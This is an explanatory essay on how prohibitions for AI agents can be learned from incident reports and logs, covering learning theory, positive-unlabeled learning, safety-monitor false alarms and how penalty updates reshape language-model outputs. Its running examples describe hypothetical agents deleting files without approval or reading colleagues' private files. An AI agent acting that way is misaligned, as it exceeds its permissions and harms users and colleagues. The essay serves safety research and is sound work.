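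The learner can still ban some kinds of action that never appear in the record. If it has seen failures where an AI deleted a colleague's file in production and its own user's file on a test machine, it also bans deleting a colleague's file on a test machine. A gap in the record is dangerous when only the missing failures would show that some feature doesn't matter.

### When a simple class is still too hard

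The formula with ln|H| doesn't work for an infinite class, such as the limits on money transfers. The usual substitute for ln|H| is the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of acts that the rules in the class can split into forbidden and permitted in every possible way. For transfer limits it is 1, because a limit can ban or allow a $200 transfer, but no limit bans a $200 transfer and allows a $300 one. For "and" rules with two or more features, the VC dimension equals the number of features.

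When the record includes permitted examples as well as failures, a class of rules is learnable from a limited number of examples exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The learner can then choose any rule in the class that fits the record. Neither statement holds when the record contains only failures.

Hanneke and colleagues give a simple counterexample, a class of rules that each forbid every act with at most one exception. The VC dimension is 1, because no rule permits two acts. But any act the learner hasn't seen could be the exception, so a learner that must never ban a permitted act can ban only the failures in its record. If a million kinds of failure are equally likely, a record of 500 covers at most 0.05% of them.

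Letting the learner ban a few permitted acts doesn't help, as long as errors on permitted acts count too. Suppose the only permitted act makes up half of everything the agent does, and the other half is spread over a million forbidden acts. The learner can't tell from the failures which unseen act to allow. If it bans every act it hasn't seen, it gets the permitted half wrong, and if it allows them all, it gets nearly all of the forbidden half wrong.

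Natarajan (in 1987) and Shvaytser (in 1990) found the exact condition for learning from failures without banning any permitted act, and Kivinen worked out the number of examples in 1995. The condition starts from what the learner can safely ban, which is only the set of acts that every rule consistent with the record forbids. The best strategy is to ban all of that set. To check whether this works, take the rule class and add every prohibition that consists of the acts several rules all forbid. Failures are enough exactly when the enlarged class has a finite VC dimension. (If the number of features can grow, the VC dimension must also not grow too fast.)

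The "and" rules pass because they are already closed under intersection. The class of rules that forbid everything with at most one exception fails. Intersecting its rules produces rules that forbid everything except a finite list of acts, and adding these lets the class split any number of acts in every possible way.

A more realistic class also fails. Suppose an agent makes payments, and each payment has a score for its size and another for how unfamiliar the recipient is. The rule forbids a payment if a weighted sum of the two scores exceeds some limit. On a chart with the scores as axes, the rule forbids everything on one side of a straight line. Such a set is called a *halfspace*, and halfspaces in two dimensions have a VC dimension of only 3.

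The learner can safely ban only the area inside the tightest polygon around the failures on the chart. A straight line can separate any point outside the polygon from all the failures, so some rule that fits the record permits that point. If all failures lie on a circle, the polygon never contains a new one, so the learner recognizes only the failures it has already seen.

*Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) shows that the same condition applies even if the learner knows that forbidden acts make up a certain share of all acts.

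### When the ban must have a particular form

So far, the learner could ban any set of acts, such as a polygon when the true rule is a halfspace. A developer may need the ban to belong to the same class as the true rule, for instance because the monitoring software accepts only a weighted sum and a limit. Theorists call a learner that does this *proper*. When the learner sees labeled examples of both forbidden and permitted acts, this requirement doesn't change which classes are learnable.

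*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies when a proper learner, which must choose its rule from a fixed class, can learn from failures alone. The learner is judged on all acts and allowed a small amount of over-forbidding. To stay within that limit, it picks a rule at random from a list of rules that all fit the record. Each act not yet known to be forbidden is banned by only a few rules on the list, so any particular permitted act has only a small chance of being banned. The paper proves that proper learning is possible exactly when the class has finite VC dimension and such lists always exist, with a length that doesn't depend on the record.

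For example, suppose each rule bans either a single act or all deletions plus exactly one kind of file reading. Once the learner has seen two different deletions, it knows that all deletions are forbidden. A learner that could choose any rule would ban only the deletions. A proper learner must also ban one kind of reading, and it may never see a failure that shows which kind is forbidden. If it picks one of 100 kinds at random, each permitted kind has a 1% chance of being banned.

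A learner without access to randomness could try to vary its choice according to the failures it happens to see. Whether that works depends on how many deletions there are. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) considers versions of this example in which the set of deletions is infinite. For one particular infinite size, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove that a successful learner exists (assuming that the axioms are consistent). This has no practical consequence for a developer, because that size is far larger than the set of all possible strings, and the paper gives a definite condition for when such a learner exists for any acts that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

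### Asking an overseer about chosen cases

Valiant's original learner could also ask an overseer whether an act of its choice, real or hypothetical, would be forbidden.

For "and" rules, a learner that can ask the overseer questions needs only one failure. Suppose it has seen the agent permanently delete its own user's file in production without approval. It can ask four questions, each changing one feature of that case. The overseer would answer that the deletion is still forbidden if the file is a colleague's or the machine is a test machine, but permitted if it is reversible or somebody approved it. So the rule forbids all irreversible operations that nobody approved, and no others. With 20 features, one failure and 20 questions identify the rule exactly, including its rare cases, while 500 random failures give only an approximation. However, the learner is no longer learning from failures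 alone, because each "permitted" answer gives it a near miss.

For halfspaces, questions make the difference between impossible and possible. Hanneke and colleagues' method on a flat chart again begins with the tightest polygon around the failures:

1. At one corner of the polygon, the learner extends the two sides that meet there, which gives a wedge containing all the failures.
2. It closes the wedge with a third line, making a triangle around the polygon.
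3. It asks the overseer about the triangle's three corners. If all three are forbidden, so is everything inside, because a halfspace that contains the corners contains the whole triangle.
4. If any corner is permitted, the learner moves to the next corner of the polygon and tries again.

At least one corner of the polygon must work. If the true boundary line slides toward the polygon without turning, it first touches the polygon at a corner. The wedge at that corner opens away from the boundary, so it lies entirely on the forbidden side, and the learner can place the third line so that the triangle's corners also lie on that side.

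The learner then bans the triangle. This ban can generalize to new failures because a triangle has only three corners. A polygon with no limit on the number of corners could fit any set of failures on a circle.

With d scores instead of two, Hanneke and colleagues prove that the number of failures needed grows roughly as d²/ε and the number of questions roughly as d³, ignoring logarithmic factors. Greater precision requires many more failures but few extra questions. Their algorithm isn't efficient, and they leave open whether any algorithm could run in a reasonable time when d is large.

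The result depends on the overseer being able to judge in-between cases. Suppose the features are all yes/no and the rule is a weighted checklist, which adds up points for certain features and forbids an act if the total reaches a limit. Hanneke and colleagues show that the class of such checklists is not learnable, even with questions, if the learner can ask only about real combinations of features. A checklist can permit any single combination and ban all the others, for instance by giving one point for each feature that differs from that combination and banning every act with at least one point. The class therefore includes every rule that bans all acts with at most one exception. When the learner faces such a rule, each answer of "forbidden" rules out only one possible exception, so it may have to ask about nearly every act.

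### What a prior adds

Valiant's guarantee treats every rule in the class as a live possibility until a failure rules it out. A developer usually knows more than that. If experience narrowed the 3.5 billion "and" rules to 100, and those 100 were still intersection-closed, the formula would give about 150 failures instead of 500. A *prior* does something similar less abruptly, by giving each rule a probability before the learner sees any failures. (A pretrained language model may get such a prior from its earlier training.)

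The learner can learn more from each failure if it assumes that every forbidden act is equally likely to appear in the record. A rule that bans 4 acts then gives each of them a probability of 1/4, and a rule that bans 8 gives each 1/8. If both rules ban all three failures in a record, the record is (1/4)³ / (1/8)³ = 8 times as likely under the smaller rule. If the two rules were equally plausible at first, the odds now favor the smaller one 8 to 1. Psychologists call this the *size principle*. The odds against the larger rule grow exponentially with each further failure that fits the smaller one, because if the larger rule were correct, it would be an ever greater coincidence that no failure fell outside the smaller one.

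In the sixteen-act world, 8 "and" rules fit the original two failures in production. With equal priors, the size principle gives a 20% probability that the same unapproved deletion on a test machine is also forbidden. That probability falls to 3% after five failures in production and to 0.1% after ten. The learner grows more confident in the narrow rule even though it has never seen a permitted act.

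A prior can offset this, but only for the first few failures. If the developer initially put the odds at 9 to 1 that production doesn't matter, the probability that it doesn't would still be 69% after two failures, but would fall below 1% after ten.

### How people infer the scope of a rule

People seem to reason partly in this way about moral and social rules. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues use the size principle to explain why their participants inferred rules against causing an outcome but not against allowing it. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the work, participants extended the rule to other actions and outcomes of the same type. The experimenters had to include failures to act among the example violations to teach participants that the rule covered them too.

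A rule against causing an outcome covers fewer cases than a rule against causing or allowing it, so the size principle favors the narrower rule. Participants needed only one violation to infer that rule, but one violation is weak evidence by itself. If causing and allowing were equally common, it would favor the narrower rule by only 2 to 1. Much of the inference probably came from a prior, such as the learned expectation that *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* proposes.

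Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested the size principle more directly by changing the size of the smaller rule. They told 480 adults about an island with roughly 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. Participants watched a video that picked out four ribbon wearers, all from the same group, as breaking a rule. They then judged whether other individuals were also breaking it.

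The researchers varied what share of the island's population belonged to the group in the video. At 20%, the group had 7 of the 35 ribbon wearers. Four random violations would then favor a rule for that group alone over a rule for everyone by (35/7)⁴ = 625 to 1. The table compares these odds with how often participants applied the rule to a ribbon wearer from the other group.

| Share of islanders in the group shown | Odds for the narrow rule by the size principle | Judgments that extended the rule to the other group |
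|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 48% |

The participants' judgments moved in the predicted direction, but much less than the odds did. With equal priors, odds of 625 to 1 would give the wide rule a probability of only 0.2%. In a fourth condition, where everyone on the island belonged to one group, participants extended the rule to a member of the other group in 71% of judgments.

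Partington and colleagues also tested 120 children. Those aged 7 and 8 took the size of the group into account, while those aged 5 and 6 mostly applied the rule to everyone. Both adults and children inferred wide rules more often than a Bayesian model with no initial preference did.

A learner that follows the size principle can recover only the scope that the examples suggest, which may not be the scope the rule ought to have. *Learning social rules* criticizes treating moral rules as arbitrary categories on these grounds. People can also ask what a rule is for and extend it to cases that serve or defeat the same purpose, as lawmakers do when they close a loophole. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, adds that many everyday wrongs are failures to act, such as unpaid debts and missed apologies, so a theory of moral learning has to explain wide rules as well as narrow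 ones.

### Whether the failures are a random sample

Participants may have extended the rule so widely because they expected wide rules, or because they doubted that the four violations were a random sample. The size principle depends on what psychologists call *strong sampling*, in which each example is a random draw from the target set. Under *weak sampling*, the examples come from a process unrelated to the rule, and someone then labels them. These examples can still eliminate rules that don't fit them, but they no longer favor small rules over large ones.

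Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, tested which assumption people make about how examples are chosen. In their model, θ is the probability that an example is a random draw from the target set, so θ = 1 is strong sampling and θ = 0 is weak sampling. In two experiments in which people generalized along a single dimension, most people's θ fell between 0 and 1. It differed greatly from person to person and depended on the pattern of the examples.

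An intermediate θ weakens the size principle. If θ is 0.5 in the sixteen-act world, three failures favor the rule that covers 4 acts over the one that covers 8 by only 4.6 to 1, compared with 8 to 1 under strong sampling. At θ = 0, the odds stay even no matter how many failures the learner sees.

Navarro and colleagues suggest that such caution makes sense because real examples are often related. They imagine someone who learns about beer from four Australian ones, two of them the same brand, all with about 4.6% alcohol. Four independent examples would be good evidence that all beer is about that strong. But these four may provide only as much evidence as one or two independent ones, so a Belgian beer at 8.5% shouldn't be very surprising.

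Failures in incident records can share a cause, which makes them weaker evidence. A learner that starts with equal priors and sees a hundred independent random failures, all in production, would be almost certain that the ban applies only there, with odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 10³⁰ to 1. If a single software bug caused all hundred, they might count as one failure, and the odds would be only 2 to 1.

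If the agent has only ever worked in production, even those odds are too high. No failure could have happened anywhere else, whatever the rule, so the absence of failures on test machines is no evidence that deletions there are permitted. The developer can't determine from the failures alone whether the agent worked only in production, and needs a record of where it worked and what it did when nothing went wrong.

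## What unlabeled behavior adds to a set of known failures

Companies that run an agent often already have unlabeled behavior in its logs, which list what the agent did and where. Most entries are harmless, but some are failures that nobody noticed. *Positive-unlabeled learning*, or PU learning, means learning from known members of a set plus an unlabeled mixture of members and nonmembers. Here the set is forbidden behavior, so reported incidents are the positive examples.

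### The rule that flags the least of the log

The simplest method discards every candidate prohibition that misses a known failure. Among the rest, it picks the one that flags the smallest share of the log.

Suppose a learner looks for the rule that forbids every known failure and flags the smallest share of an unlabeled log of an agent's acts. If 1% of the agent's acts are forbidden, the true rule flags about 1% of the log. A rule that also forbids some permitted acts flags more, so the learner can use the log to reject it. A rule can flag less than 1% only by allowing some forbidden acts. With enough known failures, at least one will probably be an act the rule allows, which eliminates the rule.

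This method can learn the class of rules that the failures-only learner could not, in which each rule forbids everything with at most one exception. If the one permitted act makes up half of the log, the correct rule flags the other half, while a rule that permits a different act flags nearly all of the log.

The log also helps interpret the hundred failures, all of which happened in production. If the log shows no work on test machines, a ban limited to production and a wider ban flag the same entries, so the failures favor neither. Suppose instead that 30% of the unapproved, irreversible deletions in the log took place on test machines. If those were forbidden too, and the failures were a random draw, the chance of seeing none of them among a hundred failures would be 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. Their absence is therefore strong evidence for the narrower ban, but only if people report failures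 on test machines as readily as failures in production.

### Dividing by the reporting rate

A developer may want the probability that an act is forbidden rather than a yes or no. The data show which acts were reported, so one could train a classifier to predict whether an act was reported. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, proved that this classifier's scores differ from the desired probabilities only by a constant factor, as long as every forbidden act has the same chance c of being reported.

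The proof takes two lines. If people report only forbidden acts, then for an act with description x,

P(reported | x) = P(forbidden | x) × P(reported | forbidden, x).

Under uniform reporting the last factor is c, so

P(forbidden | x) = P(reported | x) / c.

For example, suppose people report 20% of failures, and 500 of 1,000 acts with the same description are forbidden. People then report 100 of the 1,000 acts, so the classifier gives each act a score of 0.1. Dividing by 0.2 gives 0.5, the correct probability that the act is forbidden. Without this correction, even a certainly forbidden act would score only 0.2, and the usual cutoff of 0.5 would allow every act.

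Elkan and Noto also use the result to reweight the log. Of the 900 unreported acts in the example, 400 are forbidden, or about 44%. Each unreported act enters the training data twice, once as forbidden with weight 0.44 and once as permitted with weight 0.56.

If the reported acts are of kinds that are always forbidden, their average score is also an estimate of c. In a demonstration with artificial data, Elkan and Noto estimated a rate of 0.193 from 20 labeled examples, when the true rate was 0.2.

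### Failures that people rarely report

Now suppose people report only 5% of subtle failures, such as reading a colleague's private files. Out of 1,000 acts that fit the same description, 800 are forbidden and 40 are reported, for a score of 0.04. Dividing by the correct reporting rate of 0.05 gives an 80% chance that such an act is forbidden. A developer who assumes the uniform rate of 0.2 gets 20% and allows an act that is probably forbidden. The ranking is also wrong, because this act scores lower than the earlier one, which was forbidden only half the time.

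In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) let the reporting rate, or *propensity score*, vary from act to act. At a rate of 0.05, each report stands for 20 failures, so their method counts it as 20 forbidden acts. It also subtracts 19 acts from the permitted side to cancel the 19 unreported failures that would otherwise count as permitted. With correct rates, the resulting estimate of a classifier's error is right on average. If the developer wrongly uses 0.2, the method counts each report as only 5 failures, and the other 15 still count as permitted.

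Reports and logs alone can't reveal these rates, because a low score could mean that an act is rarely forbidden or that people rarely report it. In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018), Bekker and colleagues therefore assume that the reporting rate depends on fewer features than the prohibition does. If reporting depends only on whether the act took place in production, for example, the developer can split the data into two groups and treat reporting as uniform within each. In the paper's experiments, a method that learned the rates and the classifier together did almost as well as one given the true rates, while a method that assumed uniform reporting across all the data did clearly worse.

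A different assumption is that people report clear-cut violations more often than borderline ones. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey by Bekker and Davis (2018), shows that the scores then still rank acts correctly, even though the probabilities are wrong. The assumption could hold for payments slightly over a limit, but it fails for the private files, where the violation is fairly clear but hard to notice.

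### How common forbidden acts are

Many PU methods need the *class prior*, α, as an input. This is the share of all acts that are forbidden. If all the reports concern acts in the log, α equals the share of acts with a report divided by the reporting rate. But two reports per 1,000 acts could mean that 1% of acts are forbidden and people report a fifth of them, or that 4% are forbidden and people report a twentieth.

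Bekker and Davis list several assumptions that make it possible to estimate what share of failures people report. The strongest is that forbidden and permitted acts never look alike. A weaker one is that some recognizable kind of act is always forbidden. For example, if deleting a live database during a code freeze is always forbidden, and people reported 40 of the 200 such deletions in the log, the reporting rate for these deletions is 20%. That rate applies to other failures only if people report all kinds of failure equally often, and they probably notice a deleted database more often than most failures.

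When the failures come from a separate collection, the developer can't find their share of the log by counting. *Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Christoffel, Niu and Sugiyama, 2016) instead estimates α by comparing the distributions of the known positive examples and the unlabeled data, with a penalty to correct for the missing negative examples.

### Measuring error without permitted examples

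Developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce an estimate of its error, called the *risk*. The known failures give an estimate of under-forbidding. For over-forbidding, the developer has no permitted examples but can subtract:

permitted acts banned = share of the log banned − α × share of failures banned.

Suppose α is 10%, and the network bans 90% of known failures and 12% of the log. It misses a tenth of the forbidden acts, or 1% of all acts. It correctly bans 9% of all acts, so the other 3% it bans are permitted acts banned by mistake, and its total error is 4%. This calculation, called the *unbiased risk estimator*, avoids counting correct bans on unreported failures as mistakes, as the obvious approach does by treating the whole log as permitted.

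Because of the subtraction, a large network can push the estimate below zero by memorizing the known failures. If it bans all of those and nothing in the log, the formula gives 0% − 10% = −10% for the permitted acts it bans, which is impossible. Training pushes the network toward this result because it rewards a lower estimate.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) replaces any negative value of this term with zero. A model that memorizes the training examples still gets a perfect score of zero, but it gains nothing by pushing the term lower. When the term falls too far below zero on a batch of examples, the training procedure also adjusts the model to raise it again.

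One experiment tested both estimators on recognizing even handwritten digits, with 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits. With the unbiased estimator, the estimated training error went negative and the error on new digits eventually rose. The non-negative estimator ended with the lowest error on new digits, lower even than ordinary training on 100 even and 50 odd digits, all labeled.

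A log can replace a surprisingly large number of permitted examples. Kiryo and colleagues cite a theorem under which PU learning has the better guarantee whenever

α/√(failures) + 1/√(log entries) < (1 − α)/√(permitted examples).

With α at 1%, 100 failures and a million log entries, the left side is 0.002, so ordinary learning would need about 245,000 labeled permitted acts to match it. This makes sense because 99% of the log is permitted. However, the theorem compares error bounds instead of actual errors, and it requires a known α and a model that isn't too flexible.

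Total error is also a poor measure when forbidden acts are rare. If 1% of acts are forbidden, a network that bans nothing is right 99% of the time. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) develops a non-negative estimator for such imbalanced data, including cases where positive examples are hard to distinguish from negative ones.

### How many reports and log entries are enough

In *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, Mansouri and Ben-David (2025) calculated how much data the least-flagging method needs when at least one rule in the class is perfect. In the table, d is the VC dimension and ε is the allowed error over all acts, forbidden and permitted. The entries leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

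| How failures enter the record | Failures that suffice | Log entries that suffice | Lower bounds for any learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | d/ε | d/ε | d/ε failures, h/ε log entries |
| Selective reporting | d/(rε) | d/ε | d/(rε) failures, h/ε log entries |
| From a different distribution | d/(r²ε) | exponential in the number of features | total exponential in the number of features |

From random failures and a log, a learner can learn every class with a finite VC dimension d, including the halfspaces it can't learn from failures alone. The lower bound on the number of failures nearly matches the upper bound. The lower bound on the number of log entries depends on the *claw number* h, the largest number for which there are arbitrarily large collections of acts where, for every choice of h acts, some rule exempts those acts and bans the rest. For halfspaces in two dimensions, h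 is 1 and d is 3, so there is a gap between the bounds on log entries. The claw number is at least 1 for exactly the classes that no learner can learn from failures alone.

The developer has to set ε well below α. If 1% of acts are forbidden, banning nothing already achieves an error of 1%.

Selective reporting multiplies the number of reported failures the learner needs by 1/r, where r is the least reported group's share of the reports divided by its share of all failures. Suppose half of all failures are subtle, and people report 5% of those and 20% of the rest. Subtle failures then make up 20% of the reports but 50% of the failures, so r is 0.4 and the learner needs about 2.5 times as many reports. If people never report some kind of failure, r is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

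The learner doesn't have to know α or any reporting rate. Mansouri and Ben-David assume a perfect rule here, which means that an act's description settles whether it is forbidden. A single report is then enough to condemn every act with that description, however rarely people report them. In the example of the private files, the wrong rate led to the wrong decision because only 80% of the acts with the same description were forbidden.

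The last row covers failures from elsewhere, such as another company's agent. Some may be acts that this agent never performs, and a rule that is perfect for this agent's behavior may not cover them. Requiring the learner to cover them anyway can lead to a worse rule. Mansouri and Ben-David's algorithm divides the space of possible acts into small boxes and ignores failures in any box without log entries. It also assumes a margin, so that acts close enough together are either all forbidden or all permitted. With four features scaled from 0 to 1 and a margin of 0.1, there are 160,000 boxes. With 16 features, there are about 4 × 10²⁵. The lower bound shows that exponential growth with the number of features is unavoidable in the worst case, even for a class with a VC dimension of 1.

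### When the log is out of date

The log can also fail to match the current agent's behavior, for example if some of it comes from an older agent. Suppose that of every 100 entries, 40 are forbidden acts that only the old agent performed, 1 is a forbidden act by the current agent, and 10 are harmless acts of one kind by the current agent. The true rule flags 41 entries. A wrong rule that bans only the last two groups covers all the current agent's failures and flags 11, so the least-flagging method picks it.

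*Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* solves this by repeating the method. The learner keeps only the part of the log where its first rule might ban too much, which here is the 11 entries the rule flags, and chooses a rule again. The true rule flags only 1 of these entries, so the learner chooses it. The final prohibition bans only what every chosen rule bans. About 1/ε rounds are enough for any class with a finite VC dimension, if the log adequately covers whatever the current agent does. If only half of the log comes from the current agent, the bound on the amount of data is four times as large as when all of it does.

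Even with enough data, the computation may be infeasible. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) studies imperfect logs whose features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. It identifies a single exponent that governs both the amount of computation its algorithm needs and a lower bound for a broad family of algorithms.

### When no rule is perfect

If every rule in the class makes some mistakes but α is known, about d/ε² randomly drawn failures and as many log entries are enough to get within ε of the best rule's error. Mansouri and Ben-David prove a nearly matching lower bound, and they show that no amount of data is enough in general if α is unknown.

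The proof needs only one kind of act. Suppose the log describes everything the agent does as "deletes a file". In one world 1% of these deletions are forbidden, and in another 99% are. The log looks the same in both worlds, and so do the failures, which come from a separate collection whose size gives no information about α. Allowing deletions is wrong 1% of the time in the first world and 99% of the time in the second, and the error rates for banning them are reversed. Whichever rule the learner chooses, it makes 99 times as many errors as the best rule in one of the worlds.

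In general, the learner can't guarantee an error below max(α, 1 − α)/min(α, 1 − α) times that of the best rule, where α is the share of acts that are forbidden. This factor is 1 when α is 50%, 9 when it is 10%, and 99 when it is 1%. A simple learner can get arbitrarily close to this factor by minimizing the share of the log it flags plus the share of known failures it misses. But if α is 1% and the best rule errs on 0.5% of acts, the guarantee only limits the error to 49.5%, while banning nothing would err on 1%.

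Even a rough estimate of α helps a great deal. The learner can multiply the share of failures it misses by twice the estimate before adding the two shares. If α is 1% and the developer estimates 2%, the factor falls from 99 to 3. If the estimate is 0.5% or lower, this guarantee no longer applies, so overestimating α is safer than underestimating it.

### Incident reports, safety monitors and reward models

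Incident reports probably meet some of these assumptions. Most describe real failures, although a single mistaken report would force the least-flagging method to ban a permitted act. A company can take its reports and its log from the same agent. It is much less plausible that every failure is equally likely to be reported, since a deletion that causes a 30-hour outage is more likely to be noticed than the same deletion on a test machine. Selective reporting is more realistic, but the learner still needs every kind of failure to have some chance of being reported. A perfect rule can exist only if the log records everything the prohibition depends on. If the log leaves out approval, for example, an authorized deletion looks the same as an unauthorized one.

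A method that assumes randomly chosen labels can fail when the labels are selective. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied monitors that raise an alarm when an agent seems to act unsafely. Between 39% and 58% of the alarms were false, and the goal was to rank them so that human reviewers would see the likely false ones first. The known examples were runs verified as safe, so the target was the permitted set. A false alarm is a safe run that the monitor flagged, but all of the known examples had passed the monitor, so they included none of the runs the method needed to find.

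The monitor raised 510 alarms, of which 239 were false, so a reviewer who picked 27 at random would find about 13 false ones. The non-negative estimator also found about 13. The best existing PU method found 17, and Yan and colleagues' method found about 23. Their method adjusts the safe examples to look more like runs that the monitor would flag, and it penalizes alarms less if they look safe.

In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied PU learning to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The positive examples were answers that users copied. People leave many good answers uncopied, and they copy some kinds more than others, so the method estimates both the quality of an answer and the chance that a user would act on it. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety judgments, a reward model that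 treated uncopied answers as bad explained 55% of the variation in the true labels. The non-negative estimator raised this to 65%, and the new method reached 79%.

Wang and colleagues then used the reward models to train a language model with 7 billion parameters. Its safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 0.93 with the new method and 0.84 with the simplest method. However, they simulated the copying by hiding labels in existing datasets, and real users may copy answers for reasons that the simulation leaves out. Their guarantee also holds only if the estimated probabilities are correct.

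## What penalizing an output does to a language model

The learners described so far used each failure to rule out candidate prohibitions. Developers of language models often use a cruder method, the penalty update, which lowers the probability of one particular output. They hope that the model will also behave better in similar cases. Whether it does depends on which other outputs become more likely as a result.

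At each step, a language model gives every token a score. A function called the *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Token i, with score zᵢ, gets the probability

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …).

Penalizing an unwanted token changes the scores of all tokens at once, and it favors the tokens that were already likely. If training lowered only the unwanted token's score, the probability of every other token would rise in the same proportion.

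### Two penalties

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced a penalty called the *unlikelihood loss*. For an unwanted token with probability p, it is

L = −ln(1 − p).

The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5, and it approaches zero as the token disappears. Training works out how L responds to each score and moves the score the other way. L grows with p at the rate 1/(1 − p). Under the softmax, p grows with the unwanted token's own score at the rate p(1 − p), and it shrinks with the score of another token i at the rate p × pᵢ. Multiplying these rates gives the effect of a training step of size 1:

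- the unwanted token's score changes by −p
- the score of each other token i changes by +p × pᵢ/(1 − p).

A more obvious penalty directly lowers ln p, the log-probability of the unwanted token. The same method gives changes of −(1 − p) to the unwanted token's score and +pᵢ to the score of each other token. The table compares how strongly each penalty lowers the unwanted token's score.

| Probability of the unwanted token | Push from the unlikelihood loss | Push from the log-probability penalty |
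|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The log-probability penalty pushes hardest when the unwanted token's probability p is close to zero, and it never stops because ln p has no lower bound. The unlikelihood loss moves the scores in the same proportions, but its push is p/(1 − p) times as large, where p/(1 − p) is the odds of the unwanted token.

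### Repetition and contradiction

Welleck and colleagues wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. In one example, their baseline model continued a passage about the languages in a song by writing "Portuguese" dozens of times. They trained a model to imitate Wikipedia articles while penalizing any word that had already appeared in the passage, unless it was the correct next word. They then trained it for 1,500 more updates, about half of which penalized phrases it repeated in its own continuations.

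When the model always chose the most likely next word, the share of four-word sequences that were repeats fell from 44% to 6%, compared with 0.6% in human text. With beam search, which compares several possible continuations, it fell from 52% to 1.3%. The model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

These results don't show that the model learned a rule against repetition. In another experiment, Welleck and colleagues penalized a random 10% of the words in the model's continuations, whether or not they were repeats. Repetition still fell from 43% to 25%, though it fell further, to 13%, when the same procedure targeted repeated phrases. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from making the model's most probable continuations less likely in general.

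Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, used the same loss to reduce contradictions in dialogue. Their training data had about 310,000 coherent pairs of remarks for the model to imitate and 110,000 contradictory pairs to penalize. They measured the model's *perplexity* on each kind of reply, which is lower when the model gives the text a higher probability. A perplexity of 10 means the model gives each token a probability of 1/10 on average (using the geometric mean).

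Before this training, the model's perplexity was 12.5 on contradictory replies and 36.7 on neutral ones, which neither contradict the earlier remark nor follow from it. It ranked the neutral reply above the contradictory one in only 18% of test cases, probably because contradictions tend to reuse words from the earlier remark. After training, its perplexity on contradictions was 248.9, and it ranked the neutral reply higher in 78% of cases. In full conversations, that share rose less, from 37% to 70%.

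One of their examples suggests that the model learned more than a list of bad sentences. The trained model's perplexity on "I love running" was 226.9 after a speaker said they did not like running, and 3.1 after the speaker said they did. But the model's training included many coherent replies as well as contradictions, so this result is weak evidence of what penalties alone could achieve.

Today, developers often penalize an output as the worse half of a pair. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, describe training on such preferences as a standard way to align language models. Their starting point is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which has several variants. Someone marks one of two responses as preferred and the other as rejected, and DPO trains the model to widen the gap

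ln[π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)] − ln[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)].

Here π is the probability under the model in training, and π_ref is that under the *reference model*, a copy from before training. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one with equal weight. The weight shrinks as the gap between them widens, but it does not depend on how rare the rejected response was to begin with. A rejected response may be a failure or only the worse of two acceptable answers.

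*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) says penalties are also used in unlearning, where developers try to remove knowledge from a model, and in reinforcement learning. It also says the usual guarantees for training don't carry over. Those guarantees apply to methods that minimize a well-defined loss, while many penalties just run the training step in reverse.

### Where the lost probability goes

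Suppose someone asks an agent to free some disk space. The agent has three possible outputs, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each output has its own score. The developer penalizes B with one step of size 1 on its log-probability.

| Output | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.6 | 0.81 |
| B (penalized) | 0.30 | −0.7 | 0.11 |
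| C | 0.10 | +0.1 | 0.08 |

The last column comes from multiplying each old probability by e raised to the change in score, which gives 1.093, 0.149 and 0.111, and then dividing each result by their total, 1.353. C becomes less likely even though its score went up, because A's score went up more.

Now suppose B permanently deletes a folder without approval, A does the same thing with a different command, and C asks first. The penalty has cut the probability of B, the recorded failure, by almost two-thirds, but the chance that the agent deletes the folder without approval has risen from 90% to 92% because A has become more likely.

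With the unlikelihood loss, a step of the same size gives probabilities of about 0.70, 0.20 and 0.09, so the chance of deletion still rises slightly.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, prove that, in a simple softmax classifier, penalizing one output always raises the probability of whichever other output was most likely. The less likely outputs tend to lose probability, and they lose more when the model strongly favors one output or when the penalized output was already rare. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*.

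A short calculation shows why. For a very small step, output i gains probability only if

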